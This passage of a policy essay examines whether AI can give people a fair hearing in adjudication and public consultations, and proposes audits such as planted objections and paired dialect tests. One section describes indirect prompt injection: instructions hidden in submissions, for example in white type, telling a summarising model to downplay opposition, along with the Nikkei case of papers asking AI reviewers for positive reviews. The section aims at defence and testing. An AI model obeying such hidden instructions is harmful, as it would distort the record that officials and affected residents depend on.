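On this account the hearer must take in reasons and respond to them. This mostly governs how an authority weighs arguments and gives reasons, so it leaves the authority fairly free to use software for recording and summarising. It also doesn't require the hearer to be human. The exhausted official meets the requirement little better than the sleeping judge, while an AI that changed its ruling for good arguments and ignored bad ones would give the woman what Fuller thought she was owed. Some current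 models would not, because they pick a different winner when the order of the arguments changes.

Fuller also thought adjudication suited only some problems. In one of his examples, a woman named Timken left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whether one museum should get the Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne, and so on through the collection, so neither museum has a definite claim to prove. He called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere.

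School closures look polycentric. A district that can close any number of the ten schools on its list has 1,024 possible plans, each affecting a different set of families. Fuller thought such problems need a manager's decision or a negotiated agreement. So his argument does not entitle residents in a consultation to a judge of any kind, and their right to conscientious consideration has to come from the law of consultation and its democratic purpose.

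### Respect for a point of view

Jeremy Waldron starts from respect in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the source of the contrast between a person and a rabid animal that Lord Reed quoted in *Osborn*. He argues there against legal philosophers such as H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, who had described courts as bodies that produce binding rulings on how the rules apply to someone. Waldron objects that a secret tribunal that never let the accused speak would fit that description. He thinks most people would deny that a country with only such tribunals had a legal system at all.

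He lists ten procedural guarantees that he considers as essential as clear and public laws. They include the right to be present, to challenge witnesses, to argue about what the law means, and to hear reasons that respond to one's evidence and arguments. Only the guarantee of a legally trained judicial officer, independent of the rest of government, clearly calls for a human hearer, and a defender of AI could say its purpose is to ensure independence.

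The difficulty is that "respect" can mean two things. If respect is an attitude, only a person can have it, and an AI hearer can't give the woman what Waldron thinks she is due. But then the exhausted official doesn't give it to her either. If respect is something a state shows by how it arranges its procedures, the state could show it through a machine, provided the machine's findings really controlled the outcome. The woman with the written appeal never saw the official's attitude, so she could judge only the procedure and the answer she received.

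Using an AI listener can be insulting, even if the AI is excellent. If a tax authority gave large companies a meeting with an official and sent everyone else to a chatbot, ordinary taxpayers would learn that they ranked below the companies. This objection is about unequal treatment, so it would mostly disappear if everyone got the chatbot or if the companies preferred the chatbot.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that dignity favours human decision-makers. He points out that a welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her quickly and may simply dislike her. An impersonal machine might be easier on her self-respect. The finding that people worry less about being judged when they confide in an AI gives this view some support.

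Waldron accepts that his view makes the law less predictable, because it lets people argue about what the law means. Supporters of AI adjudication usually advertise its consistency, which serves the rule of law by making legal outcomes predictable. An adjudicator that always applied the standard reading, and couldn't consider an argument that that reading was mistaken, would fail Waldron's test however consistent it was.

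### A judge who could stand in the dock

Both of these arguments leave room for a sufficiently good machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for one that doesn't. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A juror can think of the defendant "there but for the grace of God go I", and this makes the verdict a form of self-rule. An AI can't be judged in this way, and they suggest, half jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

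This reason doesn't depend on results, so it would hold even if machines produced better ones on every measure. It applies to deciding and perhaps to weighing, but not to an AI interviewer or to an AI summary that a juror then reads. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*, saying that AI "is of us, but not actually us".

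Role reversibility fits a criminal jury, the main example offered for it, much better than it fits most hearings. A British caseworker will almost certainly never seek asylum from Britain, and a federal judge with a job for life is unlikely to claim unemployment benefit. Either these hearings already fall short of the ideal, or it is enough for the decision-maker to meet a weaker requirement, such as knowing what it is like to be frightened or out of money. The weaker requirement still excludes machines, but it is closer to an argument about understanding than one about democracy.

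Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversibility serves other ends, which an AI judge might achieve without it. One such end could be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. Under an AI judge, the citizens who approve its rules would be subject to them too. But this can't reproduce the juror's thought about this particular defendant, because citizens approve the rules before anyone has met her.

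In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim that role reversibility encourages mercy and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. The second claim has some force, because a program that lets off everyone whose facts match a pattern seems to be applying an exception to the rule, whereas a merciful judge sets aside a penalty that the rules, including their exceptions, impose. Huq's earlier article offers a reply, which is that mercy is at the judge's discretion and nobody is entitled to it, so the hope of mercy is a weak basis for a right to a human judge. It may be a better basis for a policy of using human judges, particularly in criminal sentencing, but it has little bearing on commercial disputes, such as whether a construction firm owes a supplier $20,000.

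### Someone to answer for the decision

English public law depends on having someone who can resign, apologise or appear in court, which a machine can't do. As Sales explains, the law developed without treating the state as a single legal actor, so courts directed their orders at particular officials and expected those officials to explain themselves. Today an authority facing a legal challenge must also give the court all relevant material on how it made the decision. If no official understands how the system reached its answer, the authority can't meet that duty.

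This is a strong argument for having a responsible person, but it doesn't follow that this person must do the listening. A minister answers for an interview that an official conducted and an interpreter translated, and could answer for one that an AI conducted. But a minister can't sensibly answer for an interview when nobody in the department knows what the claimant said. Sales takes some hope from the way courts adapted when large departments replaced the individual administrators of earlier centuries.

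A judge can use AI and still take responsibility for the result. Lord Justice Birss, an English judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the summary in a judgment, according to *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). He already knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph, so he could vouch for every word.

An exhausted official who signs someone else's text can vouch for very little of it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the original aim of Nevada's project, which was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, though referees now expect to have more time than that. If a referee revises the AI's draft instead of signing it, the department investigates the discrepancy. This may be a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it also means that disagreeing with the draft takes the referee more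 time and attracts attention, so making someone answerable for the ruling could reduce the scrutiny a claim gets.

### Can something hear without understanding?

The argument from understanding starts earlier in the process than the others, with how a decision-maker learns to follow rules. The Canadian scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh (2019) quotes at length in *Chief Justice Robots*, took it from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People learn to follow a rule by growing up among others who apply it, correct each other and care about getting it right, not just by studying its wording. An AI has had no childhood and has no stake in the practice, so on this view it can produce the rulings a rule-follower would without following any rules.

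When a claimant says that she left because the foreman "made things difficult", most adults can guess several things she might mean and why she put it so vaguely. If a machine only matches her words to other words, then perhaps it hasn't heard her any more than a tape recorder has. Some legal philosophers similarly argue that judgement depends on perceiving what matters morally in a situation, which they doubt a machine can do.

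If the argument is right, it affects questioning and summarising as well as deciding. Authorities could still use AI for those steps, just as they can use tape recorders, but the hearing would take place later, when a person who understands reads what the AI collected. On this view, nobody has heard the woman in the unread report. Someone who believes the AI understood her would say that it heard her but that this made no difference. She has the same grievance either way, so an authority can know it has treated her unfairly without a theory of machine understanding.

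The question becomes unavoidable only when the AI also makes the decision. Volokh answers that "rule-following is as rule-following does", and he imagines two AI judges to show this. Judge Hal applies programmed rules of law. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which is nothing like following a rule. If experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal.

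Someone who thinks a fair hearing requires understanding can reply that understanding matters most in cases nobody anticipated, which no test will include. That is a fair warning, but it is a prediction about results, and experience could refute it. They could instead argue that understanding matters even if it never changes a result, because being heard means having one's story reach another mind. Many people do care about that, for example when they confess or grieve. It is much less clear that a public body owes it to them in a dispute over a benefit, especially when the written appeal gives a claimant so little evidence that anyone understood their story.

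### Judging the judge by its opinions

Volokh would replace all these questions with a competition. For example, ten ordinary human performers and an AI would carry out ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts would mark the results without knowing whose they were. To test an AI judge, the experts might be retired judges, and the measure would be how often each contestant's opinions persuaded them. The AI would have to do at least as well as the average person it would replace, but it wouldn't have to match the best human.

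In Volokh's proposal, an AI would decide a case by writing the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome, then choosing the outcome whose opinion was most convincing. He uses persuasion because observers disagree about what is correct or wise, but each of them knows whether an opinion has convinced them. For questions of fact, he would instead test the AI on cases whose true answer the organisers already know and score it by how often it is right.

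He expects compassion to work the same way. People may refuse to call a machine compassionate, but the panel could still find its judgments more compassionate than a human's. He compares the change to promoting a junior lawyer to partner, after which the firm stops checking every brief. He thinks the public's unease may pass, as unease about in vitro fertilisation eased. In a 1969 poll, 26 percent of Americans approved of the procedure and 62 percent disapproved. By 1978, 60 percent approved and 28 percent disapproved.

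Volokh's first principle is to consider the output and not the method, which is almost exactly what Waldron criticised in Hart and Raz. A panel reading a polished opinion in favour of closing a school can't tell that it leaves out the letter about asbestos, and would find it persuasive partly because of that omission. Volokh could easily fix this, since he says the panel may look for whatever qualities it values. He would need to give it the parties' submissions and ask whether the opinion answers the losing side's best point, which is much the same as what Fuller asked for.

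Volokh also says that the AI's explanation need not be the true account of how it reached its result, arguing that human judges often can't give a true account either. But the losing party needs to know whether her argument could have changed the outcome. If some unrelated process had already settled the result, she was not heard, even if the opinion politely addresses her argument.

### A right to a better decision

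Huq examines four possible justifications for a legal right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harmful effects on society. He finds that none supports such a right in general.

His article discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into it and found the error. Huq argues that the case shows the benefit of human decisions but not the errors they can introduce. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 claims and gets 80 wrong. Human reviewers correct 30 of those but also overturn 5 percent of the 920 correct decisions, which is 46. The number of wrong decisions rises from 80 to 96.

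He has some evidence that this happens. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from a formula that had set the range of sentences, and differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessments less accurate. He also cites Flint, Michigan, which dropped a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes under public pressure, and the people who replaced it found far fewer.

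Huq would therefore give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the narrow sense, a tool is calibrated if its risk estimates roughly match what happens, so that about 20 percent of the people it rates at a 20 percent risk go on to do what was predicted. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equality. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time.

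This argument is persuasive for the predictive tools Huq had in mind, but it covers only part of a hearing. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical judgement or where there is nothing measurable to predict. Nobody can calibrate a machine on whether a school ought to close, because no later event will show whether closing it was right. His evidence also concerns people who alter a finished result, whereas a hearing gives the decision-maker information before there is a result. Learning about the sock and the asbestos would improve a machine's decision as much as a person's.

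Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the premise that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This doesn't excuse an exhausted official who gives a case no real consideration, but it does suggest that an authority should ask why he has only two minutes for it before turning to a machine.

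Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a conclusion close to Huq's about the European right in Article 22 of the GDPR. He examines the reasons for the right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He wants the law to protect human agency rather than human decisions, and he thinks a person in the loop can no longer do that alone. Letting asylum claimants read and correct the summary of their interview would seem to be an example, since it gives them an active part in the process, whereas a right to a human decision might only ensure that an exhausted official decides their case.

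The views differ on the three cases and on a fourth, in which an AI interviews the woman, weighs what she says, makes a decision, and truthfully states its reasons.

| View | Written appeal | Exhausted official | Unread report | AI hears and decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | Heard | Not heard | Not heard | Heard |
| Waldron | Heard, unless the official must judge her honesty in person | Not heard | Not heard | Depends on whether a state can show respect through a machine |
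| Role reversibility | Acceptable | A human judges, but barely | A human judges, without her account | Unacceptable |
| Accountability | Acceptable | Someone to blame, but no one who can explain | Someone to blame | Acceptable only if a person can explain and change the ruling |
| Understanding | Heard | Not heard | Not heard | Not heard |
| Volokh | Acceptable if the opinions are good | Probably fails on quality | Probably fails on quality | Acceptable if it passes the test |

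A rule requiring a human decision-maker would allow the cases of the exhausted official and the unread report, but no one in the table has a good defence of either. Their main disagreement is in the last column.

### When the alternative is no hearing

Most people would rather talk to a machine than to nobody. Sales lists round-the-clock availability among the benefits of automation. Volokh thinks ordinary people resent the courts largely because they are slow and expensive, and he expects cheap AI judging to win people over despite any unease. For the prisoner Reilly, an AI that asked about the sock and passed on his answer would clearly have been an improvement.

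The value of access depends on what people would get otherwise. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit, and 1,000 of them have a decisive fact that is missing from their forms. A human interviewer would discover it 90 percent of the time and an AI 70 percent. If the agency can afford human interviews for only a random tenth of claimants, those interviews would uncover the fact for about 90 people, while an AI that interviewed everyone would uncover it for about 700. But if the agency already interviewed everyone in person, switching to the AI would miss the fact for about 200 more people.

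The same AI system can therefore widen access in one office and reduce it in another. An authority has some control over which happens, because it can cut its staff until the only alternative to the AI is no hearing. Volokh's comparison with the average performer has the same weakness, because the average judge gets worse as caseloads grow. The fairer comparison is with the hearing the law already requires, which, under *Osborn*, an authority can't refuse just to save money.

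An agency could use the AI for everyone's first interview and spend part of the savings on interviews with an official for people who ask for one or whose honesty is in doubt. In the example, the 1,000 human interviews the agency could already afford would cover one claimant in ten. Those claimants would get a human listener at the steps where Waldron, and perhaps the woman in Nevada, would say one matters, and the other 9,000 would get an AI interview instead of just a form. The agency would still have to make sure the official read the AI interview transcript first.

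## What would an AI system need, and how could it be tested?

An agency that replaces a form with an AI interview for 9,000 claimants should know how well the interviews work before anyone's benefits depend on them. It should test for specific properties, because asking whether the system is "fair" won't produce an answer that anyone can check. Most of what courts, psychologists and philosophers ask for can be restated as properties that a system or an authority either has or lacks, and a tester can look for nearly all of them at little cost.

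| Property | Belongs to | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the people affected | System | Invite a random half of households by form and half by AI phone call, and compare who answers with who will be affected |
| Records faithfully | System | Check a random sample of transcripts against the audio, separately for each accent |
| Keeps rare objections | System | Plant invented objections and count those that reach the decision-maker |
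| Treats like submissions alike | System | Run each submission twice, changing only the order, dialect or name |
| Changes its assessment for good arguments only | System | Add a decisive document to some cases and mere insistence to others |
| Resists hidden instructions | System | Add instructions to copies of ordinary submissions and compare the results with the clean copies |
| Gives reasons that match what it did | System | Change the fact that the stated reason relies on and see whether the result changes |
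| A named person answers for the decision | Institution | Pick five submissions at random and ask that person what happened to each |
| Notice | Institution | Ask participants afterwards what they thought the AI was doing |
| Correction | Institution | Give volunteers a summary of their own account with one fact removed, and see whether they can get it restored in time |
| A route to a human | Institution | Have testers ask for a person, and record how many reach one and how long it takes |
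| A kept record | Institution | Ask an outsider to work out from the files how an old summary came about |
| Independence from the body making the proposal | Institution | Find out who wrote the AI's instructions, who chose the tests and who can publish the results |

None of these tests would have caught Haringey's mistake of leaving the alternatives out of its booklet, so somebody also has to check the questions before people answer them.

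The tests should also cover the whole process, including what officials do with the AI's output. An official may drop an objection the AI found because it seems too specific, or restore one the AI buried, and a test of the AI's output alone would misjudge both cases.

### Planting objections

For consultations, the most useful test is a planted audit. Someone outside the analysis team invents objections that could plausibly matter, such as asbestos in the roof, a bridge too weak for the school bus or a legal restriction on selling the land, and mixes them in with real responses. After the team does its usual work, the tester counts how many of the planted objections appear in the document that board members read. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

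Suppose the tester plants 300 objections and all 300 get through. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the process lost one objection in a hundred on average, the chance of losing none in 300 would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9 percent, and a higher miss rate would make that result even less likely. The test therefore supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 1 percent. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

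| Objections planted | Objections missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If a consultation contains 20 rare points that matter, a process with a 1 percent chance of missing each one has about an 18 percent chance of missing at least one.

The arithmetic assumes that the planted objections resemble real ones and that each is a separate trial. Three hundred rewordings of the asbestos letter would test little beyond that one letter. Planting all 300 objections in one consultation would make it unrealistic, because real consultations don't contain that many unusual points. Planting ten in each of 30 past consultations would be better, though misses may cluster in a few difficult consultations, and the 300 trials would then be equivalent to somewhat fewer independent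 ones. People should write the objections, ideally people who have worked in schools or care homes, because language models seldom invent the kind of personal experience that a real objection rests on. Some objections should be badly spelled, and some should appear several paragraphs into a letter about another subject, such as parking.

The tester also needs a strict definition of when an objection has reached the decision-maker. "Concerns about buildings" doesn't count, because nobody could act on it. An objection that appears only as entry 2,713 in an appendix shouldn't count either, because a tool could then pass by listing everything. A practical rule is to let someone read the report for as long as a board member normally would, then ask which problems they would want to investigate.

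The same audit should be run on the authority's old process, because otherwise the AI would be judged against a perfect one. A tool that missed 30 percent of planted objections would be a great improvement on an official who reads 200 of 5,000 responses, but it would still not be good enough to be the only reader.

Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind for a consultation tool. The closest example is in DSIT's record for Consult. The team generated responses from invented people, using themes it already knew, and tested whether the tool listed the right ones. It concluded that the list was representative and that bad spelling and grammar did not affect the tool's results. That is a good start, but the record gives no miss rate and does not mention rare themes, and the test covered only the first half of the process. The Department for Transport considers a formal check of its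 tool's theme mapping optional, and would rather officials spent their time reviewing the list of themes and reading responses for the final report. A planted audit would show whether it is safe to skip the formal check.

Planting invented claims in a live consultation takes more care, because the board might act on them, for example by postponing a closure over asbestos that doesn't exist. The tester can keep a sealed list of the invented claims and remove them before the report goes to the board. Using a finished consultation avoids this problem, but staff who know it is a test may read more carefully than usual.

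### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test compares a system's results on two versions of a submission that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. It is the simplest way to find out whether the system treats like cases alike, because testers don't need to know the right answer to tell that at least one of two different results is wrong.

Suppose a benefits agency takes 500 old claims and pays speakers of a regional dialect to rewrite each one without changing the facts. The system recommends the same result for both versions in 460 cases. In the other 40, the standard English version does better 30 times and the dialect version 10 times. If dialect made no difference, those 40 should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. The agency therefore has good evidence of bias, and can estimate that writing in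 dialect led to a worse result in a net 20 of the 500 claims, or 4 percent.

The agency also needs to run the standard version twice as a control. If identical copies get different results in 35 of 500 cases, most of the 40 differences between the standard and dialect versions come from the system's inconsistency rather than the dialect. That inconsistency is a separate fault, and about as serious for a claimant.

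Dialect is worth testing because it has affected language models' decisions before. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models matched texts in African American English and standard American English. In hypothetical criminal cases where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English about 69 percent of the time and speakers of standard American English about 62 percent. Those models are now several generations old, and a newer one may show no gap, but an authority can't assume that without testing it.

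Names are easier to deal with because an authority can remove them, so that they can't affect a model's output. Transport for London states in its *AI Public Disclosure Statement* that it removes names and contact details from consultation responses before passing the responses to any AI tool. Dialect, spelling and signs that the writer is using a second language stay in the text, and removing those would mean having another model rewrite people's words.

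The order in which an AI adjudicator reads the arguments can change who wins, so testers should swap the two sides and check whether the result changes. For a consultation, they should shuffle the responses, generate the summary again and check whether the same objections appear. If the new summary gains or loses an objection, the first one depended partly on chance.

Paired tests find only the differences that someone thought to test. An agency might check names, dialect and order and still miss that its system does worse with claims dictated over the phone. Advisers who help claimants every day are the most likely to suspect such a problem, so the agency could ask them what to vary.

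### Instructions hidden in submissions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text. Its developers train it to give priority to the instructions, but no firm barrier separates the two. If a submission contains a sentence telling the model what to do, for instance to describe the opposition as minor, the model may obey it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The sender can hide the sentence from human readers in white type on a white page, in tiny print or in parts of a file that don't show on the screen.

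In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions, such as to give only positive reviews, for any AI that academics used to review them. A public consultation is at least as tempting a target for this kind of manipulation, because it invites text from anonymous people with money at stake.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that in one demanding test of resistance to attack, a single attempt succeeded about 5 percent of the time, and attackers given ten tries succeeded about a third of the time. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. They got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time by adapting their attacks to each defence. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that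 the problem may never be fully solved. Those models are a year old, and today's are probably harder to fool, but few people who work on this would promise complete resistance.

Unlike in these tests, someone attacking a consultation can't watch the result and adjust, because the report comes out months later. But the attacker can send hundreds of submissions and, if the authority's tool is public, practise on a private copy. DSIT has published Consult's code and named the model it ran on, which lets critics look for faults but also makes this kind of practice possible.

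The damage a hidden instruction can do depends on how the model reads the responses. If the model marks the themes in one response at a time, the instruction can spoil only the marks for that response. If it reads a batch to draw up the list of themes, one submission can affect how the whole batch is represented. If an official pastes every comment into a chatbot and asks for a summary, one submission can affect the whole summary. An authority can also reduce the risk by converting files to the text a person would see, giving the summarising model no access to other systems, and having somebody read any response that appears to address the software.

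The reader shouldn't throw out a response just because it contains instructions to an AI. A resident who writes "if a computer is reading this, please make sure a person hears about the asbestos" has made a reasonable request. Someone else may have used a campaign's template without knowing what was in it. The fair course is to delete the instruction and keep the argument.

To test whether a system resists instructions placed in submissions, a tester writes the most effective instructions they can, adds them to copies of ordinary submissions, and compares the results with those for the clean copies. Passing this test is weaker evidence than passing an audit with planted objections. The calculation for 300 trials assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, but attackers, unlike residents, change what they write to defeat a summariser. An authority would have to repeat the test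 with new attacks, and should not publish a figure such as "below 1 percent" as though it were permanent.

### Testing the institution

Most of the institutional properties can fail in practice even when the paperwork is in order. For example, a council may name a responsible officer who has never seen the tool. Asking the officer what happened to each of five randomly chosen submissions would show this within an hour, and would be close to what a court might ask.

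The supplier may retire the model, so an authority may not be able to rerun it to show how a summary came about. The authority therefore needs to keep the submissions, the exact instructions, the model's name and version, the raw output and every change that officials made. An outsider can then at least see at which step an objection disappeared. These files will hold sensitive testimony, so the authority also has to decide who may open them and when to delete them.

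Independence is the property authorities are least likely to test for themselves. One inexpensive check is to let opponents of the plan write their own instructions for the summary, then run theirs and the council's on the same responses. If the two summaries give similar prominence to the same objections, the council's instructions probably did no harm. If they differ, the board could read both.

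### What existing rules ask for

British central government has the most guidance, though little of it is binding. The UK government's AI Playbook sets out ten principles for officials. They must verify AI outputs, keep meaningful human control and, according to the government's summary, guard against prompt injection with measures such as security testing and content filtering. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Neither document sets a minimum standard of performance. When barristers instructed by the Open Rights Group assessed the asylum tools against the Playbook, they complained that they couldn't tell what the Home Office meant by accuracy or what level it would regard as good.

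Since 2025, central government departments and many of their agencies have also had to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool. The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reported 125 published records. The record for Consult names the director of the Incubator for AI as the person responsible for the tool and describes the tests. The risks listed include bias and specialist vocabulary but not hidden instructions. DSIT explains there that no appeals process exists because the tool makes no decisions, and it leaves complaints to each department. Local councils, which make most decisions to close schools and care homes, are outside the mandatory scheme.

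Canada has the strongest rules for hearings. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that it covers a summary of a client's information that an officer uses to decide eligibility, even though the officer makes the decision. The Home Office's argument that its asylum summary is only an aid would therefore not exempt the tool. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, since amended, requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch, monitor results, document decisions and tell people how to challenge them. If a supplier owns the software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it, which is the most useful provision for independence in any of these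 rules.

Besides human oversight, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that help courts apply the law, to meet standards of accuracy, record-keeping and resistance to tampering. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponing these duties, as the Commission had proposed, entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The technical standards that turn the duties into tests need to be finished by then. One, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

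The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain where the category ends:

| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, even in a small claim | Yes |
| Helps an arbitrator apply the law, where the award binds the parties | Yes |
| Helps a mediator whose proposals the parties may refuse | No |
| Transcribes a hearing | No |
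| Summarises or selects the key arguments from the transcript | Possibly |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it leaves unanswered | No, if it does nothing more |

The last entry follows the same order as the railway consultation, in which officials listed the themes before using the AI's list. A judge who works this way gets the AI's help in spotting omissions without being steered by it. In a consultation, an official could write the whole report first, then have the software search the responses for objections the report doesn't answer.

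The Commission notes that a 2025 change in EU law on consumer disputes settled outside court adds a duty to tell the parties about automated decision-making and a right to have a person review the outcome. *Recital 61* in the Act's preamble states that final decisions in the courts must remain "a human-driven activity". Independence gets less protection, since the makers of most systems in this category will assess their own compliance.

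Professional standards address consultations, which these laws leave out. The Consultation Institute advises authorities to treat AI output as a first draft. It also tells them to look for coordinated AI-written responses before the analysis starts, handle them separately and document that they exist. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI, a tool English councils piloted on responses to local plans, worked best with well-structured data, clear governance and professional oversight. Neither source specifies how many responses to check or how many errors are acceptable.

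The rules deal mostly with the institution. An auditor could check today whether a department has a named owner, a notice, a log and a way to complain. The rules cover the system's accuracy and freedom from bias in general terms, and some list hidden instructions as a risk. None sets a test for whether the system preserves rare objections, so a tool could comply with all of them and still lose the asbestos letter. They also set no test for whether an assessment changes only for good arguments, whether the stated reasons are the real ones, or whether the people affected took part at all.

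### Why the demands should rise with the stakes

An authority can't run every test on every tool. If writing, planting and tracing one objection takes 20 minutes, an audit of 300 takes 100 hours and an audit of 3,000 takes 1,000. Even 100 hours would be far too much for a town choosing playground equipment. But if a national agency uses AI interviews to decide 100,000 claims a year, a 1 percent miss rate means that for 1,000 people, the official never learns something they said. If one in ten of those facts would have changed the result, 100 people a year lose money they were owed, and 1,000 hours of testing seems worthwhile.

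Small authorities can instead read every answer. At the rate the Department for Transport measured, 500 answers to one question take a person about 13 hours. A council with that many has little need for an AI summary, especially one it can't afford to test.

Under the Canadian directive's definition of procedural fairness, the degree the law requires rises with a decision's significance and its effect on people's rights. The directive divides systems into four levels to match. In the 2023 text, systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, while a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The top level also requires at least two outside experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A system's level depends on how large its effects are, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. That is sensible, because correcting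 a mistake afterwards helps someone who can be repaid but not someone who has been deported to the country they fled.

Departments work out a system's impact level themselves, using the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A system with 130 risk points scores 77 percent, which puts it at the top level. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, it may deduct 15 percent from the risk score, which lowers this system's score to about 65 percent and moves it down one level. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the points come from the department's own answers. A better rule would grant the deduction only to departments that had published their test results.

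The scale also measures the stakes for one client at a time. A consultation doesn't decide anything about a particular person, so the directive doesn't cover systems that analyse responses to a policy proposal, though the government invites departments to comply voluntarily. Haringey's scheme cut support for thousands of poor households by about a fifth. A federal department that used AI to analyse the objections to a cut like that would have to meet fewer requirements than one that used it to help decide a single household's claim.
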